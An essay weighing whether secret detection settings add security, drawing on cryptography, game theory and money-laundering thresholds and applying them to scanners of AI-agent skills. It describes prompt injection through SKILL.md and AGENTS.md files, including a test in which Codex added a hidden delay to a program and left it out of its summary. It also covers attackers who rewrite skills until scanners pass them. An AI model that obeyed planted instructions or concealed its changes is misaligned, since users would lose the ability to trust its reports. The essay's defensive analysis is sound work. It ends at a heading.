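# Does keeping a defence's details secret add security once its technique is public?

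## What can be kept secret in a defence

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Engineers usually object to it in the strict sense, where hiding is the main protection. Cryptographers have distrusted it since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that an army's cipher should stay safe even after the enemy has captured everything but the key. Most defences are not ciphers, but many have a public method and private settings. For example, a bank will say that it watches for card fraud, but not which purchases set off the alarm. People in computer security have long disputed whether keeping the settings private makes such a defence stronger once the method is public. The question now matters to people who protect AI agents, which are programs built on language models that read files, run commands and carry out tasks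 for their users.

### The layers of a skill scanner

An agent can gain a new ability by installing a skill, a package of written instructions and scripts. Anyone can publish a skill, and some people publish skills that steal passwords. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner of the same name that checks each skill before the agent receives it. The scanner intercepts the download and searches the text for 530 patterns, including commands that access a file of cloud passwords. By default, a skill with no matches goes through without further checks. If there are matches, the scanner sends the passage around each one to a language model, which answers "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious" and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. A final component turns the answer into an action: block, quarantine, warn or allow.

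The owner of a defence like this could try to hide any of three layers. The first is the technique, or general method, which here is a pattern filter followed by an AI judge. Little is left to hide at this level. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine skill scanners and found two basic mechanisms. Five scanners match fixed rules, one asks a language model for a verdict, and three do both.

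Implementation details are the particulars of one deployment. For SkillGate they include the patterns themselves, the 500 characters of text that the scanner keeps on either side of a match, the wording of the judge's instructions, and the confidence of 0.7 at which a "malicious" verdict blocks the installation. They also include blind spots, which are folders, file types or stretches of text that a scanner never reads. All nine scanners in the survey have some. Implementation details can differ between two owners of the same product. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a comparison of scanners, tests Cisco's Skill Scanner with and without its language-model analyser, and an attacker who knows only the product's name does not know which version is running.

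A key is a secret value that the defender chooses at random and can easily replace without redesigning the defence. A password is a familiar example. SkillGate has no key, because none of its steps depends on a random secret.

Details and keys differ in how well a defender can reason about them. Commenting on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog essay by the security researcher Gene Spafford, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a defender can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key, and has no hope of calculating the odds of someone guessing a design. Nobody can say how likely a stranger is to guess that a scanner blocks at 0.7. (It is a round number, so perhaps quite likely.)

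Yang and colleagues released SkillGate's code with all 530 patterns, so its default details are public. A company that installs it can still change the settings and keep the changes secret.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for

The rule people most often cite against keeping details secret comes from military cryptography, where the problem is rather unlike a scanner's. The Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs was writing about a method of encrypting dispatches that an army's commanders could use indefinitely, not a cipher for a few people briefly exchanging letters. The commanders could not change their arrangements at will, and they must never carry a paper that would help the enemy read a captured message.

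For that purpose he listed six requirements. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. It must not require secrecy, and its capture by the enemy must do no harm. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The other three requirements concern convenience. The cipher must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be usable without mental strain or a long list of rules.

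The demand that the system not require secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. In its modern form, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the wider lesson that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

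Kerckhoffs applied the word "secrecy" to the material parts of a system, its tables, codebooks and machines, and expressly not to the key. He argued that this secrecy could fail even without traitors, because if many officers hold a codebook, the enemy could capture it in any engagement that one of them fights. He cited Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. He was also less confident about keys than the principle's later admirers tend to be. He wrote that the freedom to change them was essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on during a long campaign.

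Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the requirement into a mathematical assumption. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible operations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The key selects one of them, Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the coded text E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which is known as Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, the enemy has the entire family of operations and the probability of each key, and lacks only the value of i.

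Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, and expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not. One reply was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. His other reply bears more directly on scanners. An enemy who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as one more part of the key. If the three are equally likely, hiding the type triples the number of possibilities. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so the tripling adds almost no security.

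A hidden rule or threshold acts as a key, but often a poor one. It may have few plausible values, some likelier than others, and replacing it can mean rewriting part of the defence. A large number of possible keys doesn't make a defence secure if its public method is weak. Shannon calculated that about 30 intercepted letters of an enciphered English message are enough, in theory, to narrow a substitution cipher to a single solution, even though the cipher has about 10²⁶ possible keys.

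### Depending on a secret and merely having one

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer must not depend on a design staying secret, but may still choose not to publish it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) makes the same distinction in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, using the US National Security Agency as an example. By his account, the agency withheld its ciphers during the Cold War to deny its enemies the benefit of its expertise, but the ciphers did not need the secrecy to be secure. An unpublished cipher can satisfy the principle if it would remain secure once its design became known.

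Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He thought officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders that give keys away. This argument for openness is separate from the requirement, which one can accept without it.

Outside cryptography, the key is harder to separate from the design. Schneier holds that if a design has to stay secret, it is really part of the key and its owner should treat it that way. A cipher's designer can compress all the necessary secrets into one short value. An airline can't do this because its potential secrets include the procedures for searching passengers, the settings of the bomb detectors and the design of the cockpit door, and different groups of people know each of them. In a computer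 network, Schneier ranks the exact settings of firewalls and intrusion detectors as more secret than their location, and their location as more secret than their brand. A skill scanner is similar to a firewall in that its owner has settings to protect and often no key, so citing Kerckhoffs does not settle whether keeping those settings secret adds security.

### Measuring what secrecy adds

Hiding a defence's details adds security if it makes an attack less likely to succeed, increases the resources an attack requires, or lengthens the time before the first success. A test of this must compare the secret defence with the same defence when everything is disclosed except the key, if there is one. Comparing a secret scanner with no scanner would also count the benefit of having a scanner.

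Suppose, with invented figures, that a scanner stops 90% of malicious skills while its rules are private. If it would still stop 85% after the rules were published, secrecy contributes five percentage points and the method contributes the other 85. If it would stop only 20%, secrecy contributes 70 points, and the owner is relying on obscurity in the strict sense.

Effort and time are harder to interpret. Spafford, in the CERIAS essay, counts any increase in the attacker's "work factor" (the effort a successful attack takes) as some security, and adds that probing for hidden details may give the attacker away. The value of a delay depends on what happens when it ends. Kerckhoffs thought a military cipher had to last longer than the three or four hours that some people considered enough for battlefield orders. A besieged commander's message to a relieving army can stay sensitive for days, and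 once the enemy has solved one dispatch, they can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. Scanners have a similar weakness, since an attacker who finds one way past the rules can reuse it until the owner notices and changes them.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the defence's design, rules and code, while a black-box attacker sees only how the defence responds to what they submit. Ji and colleagues assume a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power. This attacker can read the scanner's rules, prompts and lists of exceptions, which are all open source, but can interact with the victim's agent only through the skill.

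An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and may have either kind of access. *SkillMutator* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on skills, includes a loop that scans each altered skill and rewrites any that a scanner flags. In principle, such a loop can run on pass-or-fail verdicts alone.

Hiding a defence's details limits only what an attacker knows. It can turn a white-box attacker into a black-box one, but it does not stop anyone from trying again. The security it adds is the difference between what those two attackers achieve with the same number of attempts.

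Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know that the SkillGate scanner is in use, has not seen its rules and does not adapt. Under that assumption, they report that it caught 77% of malicious skills (its recall) and mistakenly flagged 1.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The rules are on the internet, so a real attacker may well know more than the one in the test.

### Files that agents obey

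An instruction file is a text file that an AI agent reads and follows as guidance. AGENTS.md holds guidance for one software project. OpenAI contributed the format to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains it and lists its usual contents as build commands, test commands, file boundaries and conventions, in ordinary text with no required fields. CLAUDE.md does the same job for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill's instruction file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a description, which the agent uses to judge when the skill is relevant. The rest of the file contains instructions and often scripts for the agent to run.

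A developer writes AGENTS.md for the agent to follow, and the agent treats it as trusted. This becomes a problem when someone else writes the instructions. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *SkillsMetric* that the software running a skill typically passes SKILL.md to the language model as though the user had written it, so a stranger's instructions carry the user's authority. They put the number of community-made skills in circulation at more than 138,000. In February 2026, according to a report cited by Yang and colleagues, security researchers found 1,184 malicious packages in a single registry, ClawHub, about a fifth of its listings.

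In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text for an AI model to read and follow as an instruction. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are a convenient place for this text. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a doctored software library added a malicious AGENTS.md to a project. When the developer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change a greeting, Codex put a five-minute delay into the program and didn't mention it in its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to what a malicious library can already do, and NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment.

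One of the three ways defenders deal with instruction files is to screen those from strangers, as SkillGate does. *SkillMutator* defines this kind of scanner as one that reads the whole package, including scripts and supporting files, and flags or passes it before the agent loads anything.

They can also check that their own files are unchanged. NVIDIA recommends using tools to enforce the integrity of files like AGENTS.md and setting up alerts for unexpected changes. A common technique is to store a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code computed from its contents, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. It is easy to add a secret number, or key, to this computation, so that an attacker who alters the file cannot produce a matching fingerprint without the key.

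Defenders can also plant instructions to expose unwanted agents. The operator of an online survey meant for people might hide a line in the page that no person would notice, asking any AI that reads it to include a certain odd word in its answer. A reply containing that word probably came from an agent. The word is a canary, a planted item or phrase that reveals an intrusion or a change when it is read, repeated or missing. Ji and colleagues use a related trap against malicious skills. They run the skill in a sealed-off environment, plant markers in the sensitive data it reads, and watch where the markers turn up. If the survey operator draws a new word at random for each visitor, that word is a key. The phrasing and position of the hidden line are implementation details, and every agent that visits the page receives both.

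## The case that hiding details weakens a defence

Kerckhoffs asked only that a system stay safe if the details of how it works got out. Many people in computer security go further and argue that hiding those details tends to make a defence worse. They accept that secrecy makes an attacker work somewhat harder, but they think it hurts the defender more, because it keeps away the people who would have found the mistakes and lets everyone else assume there aren't any.

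### Open design

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight principles for protecting information. One of them, open design, is that "the design should not be secret". Like Kerckhoffs, they wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism.

They gave three reasons. Many reviewers can examine a public mechanism without anyone worrying that the review will compromise it. Sceptical customers can check for themselves that the system is good enough for their purpose. And it is unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret.

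They had good reason to want reviewers. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems, and every time, they had found that users could write programs to get information they had no right to see. Nobody had a complete method for building a large system without such flaws, so someone had to look for them.

The argument about distribution applies more strongly to a rule that ships in every copy of a product, which attackers can buy, than to a threshold that one company has changed on its own scanner. The argument about reviewers applies to both, since the company may have chosen its threshold badly and no outsider can point that out while it is secret.

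University courses still teach the principle. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a lecture on computer security, reproduces the original page, including a footnote in which Saltzer and Schroeder report an objection without answering it. Some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a mechanism must not depend on attackers' ignorance but wanted to keep its design secret anyway. They said a secret design could make breaking in significantly harder and, above all, increase the attacker's risk of detection.

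### Secrecy as a shield for bad products

By 2004 the argument had moved from keeping designs secret to keeping flaws secret. That June the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, for fear that terrorists would use them as a "virtual road map". Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, replied that the secrecy would mostly benefit the telephone companies. When outage reports are public, customers can compare companies, and a company with a poor record has to improve.

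Schneier called public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security" and cited software as evidence. Before researchers routinely published bugs, he wrote, software companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them. Customers bought the products believing they were secure.

He also argued that secrets are fragile. An owner can replace a leaked key but cannot make a leaked design secret again. Scanner settings fall between the two. Changing a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 takes a minute, but it also changes which skills the scanner blocks, so the owner can't change it as freely as a password.

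Schneier concedes in the essay that secrecy helps in limited circumstances, and that it hides weak points from "dumb" terrorists who could not have found them themselves. His examples, outages and bugs, are repairable faults. He objects to secrecy largely because it removes the pressure to repair them, and this objection is weaker where there is no fault to repair.

### False confidence and absent testers

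Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede more to the other side, calling the idea that hiding helps "in a technical sense *correct*". If a team builds the best defences it can and then, as a last step, decides not to publish the design, attackers may well find the system harder to break because they first have to work out what it is. The paper's principles also don't require an owner to publish every detail.

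Critics argue that relying on secrecy is risky and can give the owner a false sense of security. They also argue that secrecy weakens systems over time, chiefly by keeping outsiders from examining them. Programmers sum up the value of outside scrutiny in Linus's Law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

When the US standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers, it runs competitions in several rounds, requires a full public description of every candidate, and invites anyone to attack them. These competitions are the best-known success of public review, but companies still use the winning ciphers inside products whose wider designs they keep secret.

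Hall and colleagues' longest example is anonymised data. Organisations published census records, people's Netflix histories and data on students, believing that nobody could connect the records to individuals. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but companies and researchers changed their habits only after some researchers identified people in the published data. Further public testing showed that no anonymisation technique worked perfectly, and organisations now seem slower to publish such data. This is a good example of outsiders finding what insiders had missed, but nobody could withdraw the records once they were out.

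Outsiders have to be willing to look for flaws, and companies often discourage them. Terms of service commonly forbid researchers to probe a product, and Hall and colleagues found such terms even in some bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), eight hunters recalled companies taking legal action against people who do this work. Participants ranked legal threats as their second least important challenge, but they were all people who had kept hunting, so the ranking leaves out anyone who quit because of such threats.

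Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will study it. Hall and colleagues note that open code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. The case against secrecy therefore depends on who examines a system and whether secrecy changes that mix of people.

### A model of who looks

Park and Park (2026) write in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that nobody had analysed that question rigorously. (Sunoo Park also co-wrote *The Pitfalls*.) The field had long experience and some anecdotes. Data are hard to get because a researcher would need to know what would have happened to a secret system if it had been public. Park and Park instead used game theory, which works out what people would do if each pursued their own interests.

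The players are good and bad hackers. Good hackers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and bad ones exploit it or sell it to someone who will. A win is usually worth more to a bad hacker, since ransoms and stolen data can bring in millions of dollars, while a good hacker gets the satisfaction of helping, some reputation and perhaps a bounty.

The simplest version has two hackers and two systems that are identical except that one is open and the other closed. Examining the open system carries no penalty, while examining the closed one carries a penalty k, which can include both the work of understanding an undocumented design and the risk of a lawsuit. Each hacker chooses one system, or neither, without knowing what the other will do. The first to find a usable flaw in a system wins it.

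When several hackers examine the same system, skill affects who gets there first. Hacker i wins with probability

w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)],

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. A hacker with three times a rival's weight wins three times out of four. A hacker who examines a system alone always wins it, so closed systems are not impenetrable here. They are only more expensive to examine.

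Park and Park call one system more secure than another if a good hacker is more likely to win it and a bad hacker less likely. They look at equilibria, which are sets of choices where no hacker could do better by changing only their own choice.

To see how a hacker chooses, let p_C be the chance of winning the closed system and p_O the chance of winning the open one, given what the rival is likely to do. If a win is worth V, the closed system pays V·p_C − k on average and the open one pays V·p_O. The closed system is the better choice when

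p_C − p_O > k/V.

A win is worth V_B to a bad hacker and a smaller amount, V_G, to a good one. So k/V is smaller for the bad hacker, who will pay to examine the closed system for a smaller improvement in the odds. Whenever a good hacker would pay, a bad hacker of the same skill would too, but in some cases only the bad one would.

Park and Park conclude in Lemma 1 that if V_B ≥ 2k, the winner of the closed system is more likely to be bad than the winner of the open system. To prove this, they rule out equilibria in which good and bad hackers always behave alike. The two hackers can't both be certain to choose the closed system, because either could switch to the empty open one and win it at no cost. They can't both be certain to choose the open system either. A bad hacker with the lowest skill would win there less than half the time, and so would earn less than V_B/2. The same hacker would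 earn V_B − k by examining the closed system alone, which is at least V_B/2 when V_B ≥ 2k. At some levels of skill, then, bad hackers go to the closed system and good ones to the open system.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier with a simplification that Park and Park do not make, which is to give both hackers equal skill. A shared contest is then a coin toss. Suppose that each hacker is bad with probability 0.2, that a win is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, and that k is 1. (The figures are invented.)

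Suppose also that bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers the open one. A bad hacker who chooses the closed system wins for certain if the rival is good and half the time if the rival is bad, so the chance of winning is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. That is worth 9, or 8 after the cost. Switching to the open system would lower the chance to 0.6, worth 6. A good hacker has the same chances but smaller prizes, and would expect 1.2 from the open system and 0.8 from the closed one. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

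A bad hacker never wins the open system, but wins the closed system whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In the other 64% of cases, nobody examines the closed system, so its flaw remains for someone to find later.

This result depends on k. When k is above 3, a bad hacker is no longer sure that the closed system is worth the money, and in the equilibrium where both hackers follow the same rule, bad hackers choose between the systems at random.

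| Cost k | Bad hackers who examine the closed system | Chance that a bad hacker wins the closed system | Chance that a bad hacker wins the open system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | half | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 4.5 | a quarter | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 0.20 |

When k, the cost of examining the closed system, is above 5, secrecy succeeds completely. A bad hacker who examined the closed system alone would keep less than 5 after paying that cost, but can expect 5 from sharing the open system, which is free to examine. The bad hackers therefore choose the open system, and nobody examines the closed one.

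The row for 4.5 is more awkward for the argument. V_B is still greater than 2k there, and the lemma's conclusion still holds, since all winners of the closed system are bad, compared with about 16% of winners of the open one. But a bad hacker wins the closed system less often than the open one, because most of the time nobody tries. The lemma only compares cases where someone wins, while an owner also cares how often that happens.

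### Many hackers

Park and Park deal with this gap by adding more hackers. In the larger model the number of hackers is random, with an average of λ, and each is bad with probability β. A win is worth z·V, where V is the value of the system and z measures how motivated that particular hacker is. Some good hackers can now be keener than some bad ones, but at every level of z a smaller share of bad hackers than of good ones falls below it. Theorem 1 then holds in every equilibrium:

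- (a) If a system has a winner, that winner is more likely to be good in the open system than in the closed one.
- (b) If λ is large enough, the overall chance that a good hacker wins is higher for the open system.
- (c) If λ is large enough, the overall chance that a bad hacker wins is higher for the closed system, provided that very strong motivation is more common among bad hackers.

Let h_G(z) and h_B(z) be the densities of good and bad hackers at motivation z. The proviso in (c) is that, above some level of z, the ratio h_G(z)/h_B(z) never exceeds a fixed number smaller than 1. This condition keeps the difference between the two systems from disappearing as the crowd grows.

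As λ rises, the open system becomes more crowded and any one hacker's chance of winning there falls towards zero, so the most motivated hackers decide that the closed system is worth its cost. With enough hackers, both systems almost certainly have a winner. If five hackers examine a system on average, the chance that none does is under 0.7%. The owner can then no longer expect the system to go unexamined, and the outcome depends on who gets there first. A second theorem extends the result to many systems with different values and costs.

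The number of hackers required need not be very large. Park and Park calculated upper limits on it for a group in which 20% of hackers are bad. When good hackers were half as motivated as bad ones on average, the limit was between 6 and 28, depending on the cost of the closed system and the spread of skill. The result requires more hackers when the two groups are more alike. With average motivation of 1.9 for good hackers and 2 for bad ones, the limits ranged from 15 to 4,303. These limits are deliberately cautious, and the true numbers are probably lower.

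Assuming even hundreds of hackers is reasonable for a popular operating system or messaging app, but less so for the private settings of one company's skill scanner. If only two or three people ever consider examining those settings, the situation is closer to the small example, where a high enough cost can keep everyone away.

### Where the model stops applying

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that at least some good hackers, however small a fraction, can examine open systems without effort. Park and Park think this is realistic because people often discover flaws by accident. If examining a system takes everyone even a little effort, the proof for very large crowds can fail. Competition then drives all but the most motivated hackers out of every system, and the mix of good and bad hackers approaches the same limit in all of them.

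They reply that real crowds are finite. With a moderate number of hackers, a small fee hardly changes who examines what, so they expect the open system to remain safer. That is plausible, but they have not proved it. Accidents also seem less likely to provide free help for a scanner, since someone has to compare hundreds of patterns with the ways a malicious skill could be written.

The cost k also combines factors that an owner can change separately. Park and Park count a system as open partly because its owner promises not to sue researchers or offers to pay them, but a company could do both and still keep its rules private. In the worked example, some good hackers begin to examine the closed system once k falls below 0.6, so an owner that can't or won't publish its rules may still gain from welcoming outside researchers.

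#### Rules that stop working once read

A more basic difficulty is that the model is about flaws somebody can fix. When a good hacker wins, the owner repairs the system and the danger passes. For example, if a scanner never reads a certain folder, a good hacker can point that out and the owner can have it read the folder. But the scanner's list of suspicious phrases can work exactly as intended, and attackers who see it can still learn which phrases to avoid.

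Changing this one assumption in the worked example reverses the result. Suppose that any bad hacker who reads the rules can get past them, and that a good hacker's report changes nothing. A bad hacker then earns 10 for certain from the open system and 9 from the closed one, so all the bad hackers attack the open system. The probability of an attack is 0.36 for the open system and zero for the closed one. Bad hackers with time for both systems would attack both, since 9 is still worth having, and secrecy would gain the owner nothing. Real rules lie between this extreme and the original model, because a good hacker's report can also lead the owner to write a better rule.

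Park and Park say that a longer search, with many flaws to find, would be a series of games like theirs, and that they would not expect this to change the result qualitatively. This applies to a system that improves as people find its flaws. They do not discuss detection rules, and their reasoning does not cover a rule that loses its value when someone reads it.

Hall and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to the measures AI developers use to train and restrain their systems. Publishing a measure can make it easier to game, and so make the whole system less useful. They know of no good parallel in security research, though a scanner's threshold looks a lot like one. They still see benefits in openness, because outsiders cannot properly analyse a system if its description leaves out the measures. Swire starts from a similar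 contrast in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. Nobody expects a military base to reveal where its booby traps are, but a software developer often has to reveal a lot of code before others will trust it or know how to run it.

#### Hired testers

A defender can also pay for scrutiny without publishing anything. Companies already hire outside auditors and employ staff to attack the company's own systems. If these testers can see every detail, secrecy does not hinder them, and the defender does not have to wait for a good hacker who is willing to pay k.

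The worked example shows how much this could help. Suppose a hired team has a 50% chance of finding the closed system's flaw before any hacker does, and hackers know this. Examining that system alone is now worth 5 to a bad hacker, or 4 after the cost, while the open system is still worth at least 5, so nobody examines the closed system.

But that comparison gives testers only to the closed system. If the open system has the same team, bad hackers return to the closed one, where they expect 3.5 instead of 3. They win it with probability 0.18 and never win the open one. Hired testers halve the danger, but secrecy remains a disadvantage until they find the flaw first more than 80% of the time in both systems. Beyond that point, bad hackers expect too little to justify an attack, so they leave the closed system alone.

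Real testers may not be that good. They share an employer and perhaps its assumptions, and customers must rely on the company's account of what they found. Hall and colleagues note that firms often promise in advance to release an auditor's report, which partly answers Schneier's complaint that customers cannot judge what they are buying.

#### AI and the NHS repositories

AI tools have made finding flaws much easier, so more people can now hunt for them. Park and Park think this could strengthen their result. Good hackers may find reporting less rewarding, because developers are struggling to keep up with the reports and fixes come late. Bad hackers may profit more, because AI makes flaws easier to exploit. Both changes would widen the difference in motivation that the theorem depends on.

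Slow fixes also count against openness, though. If the owner takes months to fix a flaw that a good hacker has found, a bad hacker may find it in the meantime, and published code makes that easier. The model leaves out this risk by treating the danger as over once a good hacker finds the flaw first.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, reversed its policy because of this worry. It told staff that all source code repositories must be private by default from 11 May 2026, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. The decision followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, which uses one of Anthropic's AI models to find flaws (Willison, 2026). Advocates of openness hope that outsiders will find and report flaws, as happened here, but NHS England responded by closing its code.

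Three days after the deadline, the British government published contrary guidance. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* advises departments to keep code open by default and to close it sparingly. It attributes most of the risk to the weaknesses themselves and to slow repairs. It also acknowledges that publishing code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase the effect.

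Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, criticise NHS England for closing several hundred repositories without publishing a threat model (an account of which attackers it had in mind and what they could do) or any evidence that the closures deprived attackers of a meaningful advantage. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that NHS England was still withdrawing code by late November, although its own standard requires new code to be "open and reusable". Closing a repository does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

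## The case for keeping detection details private

The best argument for secrecy is compatible with much of the argument for openness. The owner should still hire reviewers, fix bugs and build defences that work against an informed attacker, and should withhold only the details that lose their value when attackers learn them, such as a scanner's list of suspicious phrases.

### Barriers and proxies

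A barrier still works against an attacker who understands it. If an agent runs in a sealed-off environment that contains none of the user's passwords, a malicious skill cannot steal them there, even if its author knows how the environment is set up. Barriers can have bugs, which outside reviewers are good at finding.

A detector usually cannot observe bad intentions, so it relies on a proxy, a sign that often accompanies bad behaviour and is easier to measure. The SkillGate scanner, for example, searches for commands that touch a file of cloud passwords because skills that steal passwords often contain such commands. A defence relies on a proxy, rather than acting as a barrier, if an attacker could change what it measures and still do the harm. An attacker who knows which commands the scanner looks for may be able to write a skill that steals the passwords without them.

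Some proxies are easier to evade than others. An attacker can rename a file in a second but can't quickly acquire ten years of ordinary banking history. Secrecy should therefore add the most security when the proxy is easy to change, and very little when it is hard.

### A public threshold and private rules

American banks have used both public and private proxies for decades. They must tell the US Treasury when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Most such transactions are lawful, but many criminals have a lot of cash to deposit. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, notes that the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department might raise its reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury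 Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Because the reporting threshold is public, people can stay below it. Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days.

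Banks also use monitoring software to catch such customers. It raises alerts at thresholds that each bank sets and keeps confidential, and staff then either dismiss the alert or report the customer to the authorities. Someone who splits a deposit knows how to avoid the first rule but has to guess the thresholds for these alerts.

The number of people who split cash transactions to avoid reporting is uncertain. According to GAO, FinCEN counted more than 500,000 reports of suspected structuring in 2023, about one for every 40 reports of large cash transactions. That count omits people the banks missed and includes some who were probably not laundering money. Bank staff told GAO's auditors that some customers seem to split transactions because they are uncomfortable giving personal details.

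Cryptocurrency offers a cleaner measurement. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an international standards body, told exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold and others required checks on everyone. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, analysed about two months of trades from 22 exchanges. The study grouped trades into bands 10 dollars or euros wide, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and compared the curve with the actual number of trades within 100 dollars or euros below the threshold.

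Where exchanges checked only the larger trades, most estimates of the excess were between 2 and 3, and the estimate for trades of Bitcoin into yen was 8. Nershi interprets these as two to three times, and eight times, the expected number of trades, which seems too high. The published formula divides the total excess in all ten bands by the expected number of trades in one band, so an estimate of 2 to 3 should mean 20% to 30% more trades than expected across the ten bands, and 8 should mean 80% more. Even on this lower reading, many customers were keeping their trades just below the size that triggered checks.

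Exchanges that checked everyone had no excess of trades just below the threshold, and neither did unregulated ones. The British Virgin Islands introduced a $1,000 threshold for checks in July 2020. Among Bitcoin trades within $250 of that threshold, the share in the last $10 below it then rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges. An average $10 band would have 2% of these trades. Nershi had little data from before the change and could not tell which traders were criminals.

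The best objection is that a public threshold also helps the bank. According to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper on money laundering, screening software detects split deposits so easily that bank staff regard the resulting reports as something of a nuisance. A run of deposits just below $10,000 is suspicious only because the threshold is public. Publicity also helps prosecutors. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it, and keeping the threshold secret would make this even harder.

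But the signal helps only if somebody acts on it. Nershi found that the excess persisted throughout the two months, even though exchanges should treat such trades as high-risk under international guidance. The figures also don't show how much secrecy would have helped, because they compare a public threshold with no threshold, not with a secret one.

### How often an attacker can try

Swire (2004), a law professor and former White House privacy official, tries to explain in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* why sensible people disagree about secrecy. He begins with the computer scientists' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships", which are each good advice under different conditions.

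Disclosure can help attackers by telling them something new, and it can help defenders by prompting repairs and warning others. Open-source programmers expect attackers to learn little and defenders to gain a lot, while military planners expect the opposite. Swire judges which view fits a particular case by how well a hidden feature works against the first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much an attacker learns from each one, whether attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks.

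Swire rates these factors only as high or low. Some invented figures make the interaction clearer. Let L be the chance that one attempt reveals a hidden rule, and suppose that every attempt has the same chance. The rule then stays hidden through n attempts with probability

(1 − L)ⁿ.

If L is 1%, the rule has a 90% chance of surviving ten attempts and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. If L is 10%, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts and almost certainly won't survive a hundred. Ten attackers who each make ten attempts and share what they learn are equivalent to one attacker making a hundred.

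*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, explains that secrecy helps an eavesdropper a great deal. L is low in this case because people who don't know their phone is tapped learn nothing from another call. An attacker who can repeatedly submit skills to a scanner and read the verdicts is much better placed to learn.

Attempts also differ in how much the attacker risks. A burglar who sets off a hidden alarm may go to prison and never try again, so the number of attempts stays small. Someone testing a website from another country may risk nothing.

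Swire concluded that there is no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called this "simply wrong" in a mailing-list reply. People notice if someone steals their chair, but they may not know that someone has broken into their computer. This is a serious objection to applying the military conclusion to software, because a defender who does not notice an attack has no reason to change the defence. It is a weaker objection to the model, which already takes into account whether the defender can respond.

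An owner may also want secrecy for commercial reasons, such as protecting a trade secret from rivals. In a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates this motive from the security one. Outsiders often can't tell which motive a company has when it says its detection rules must stay private.

### Trial runs at the airport

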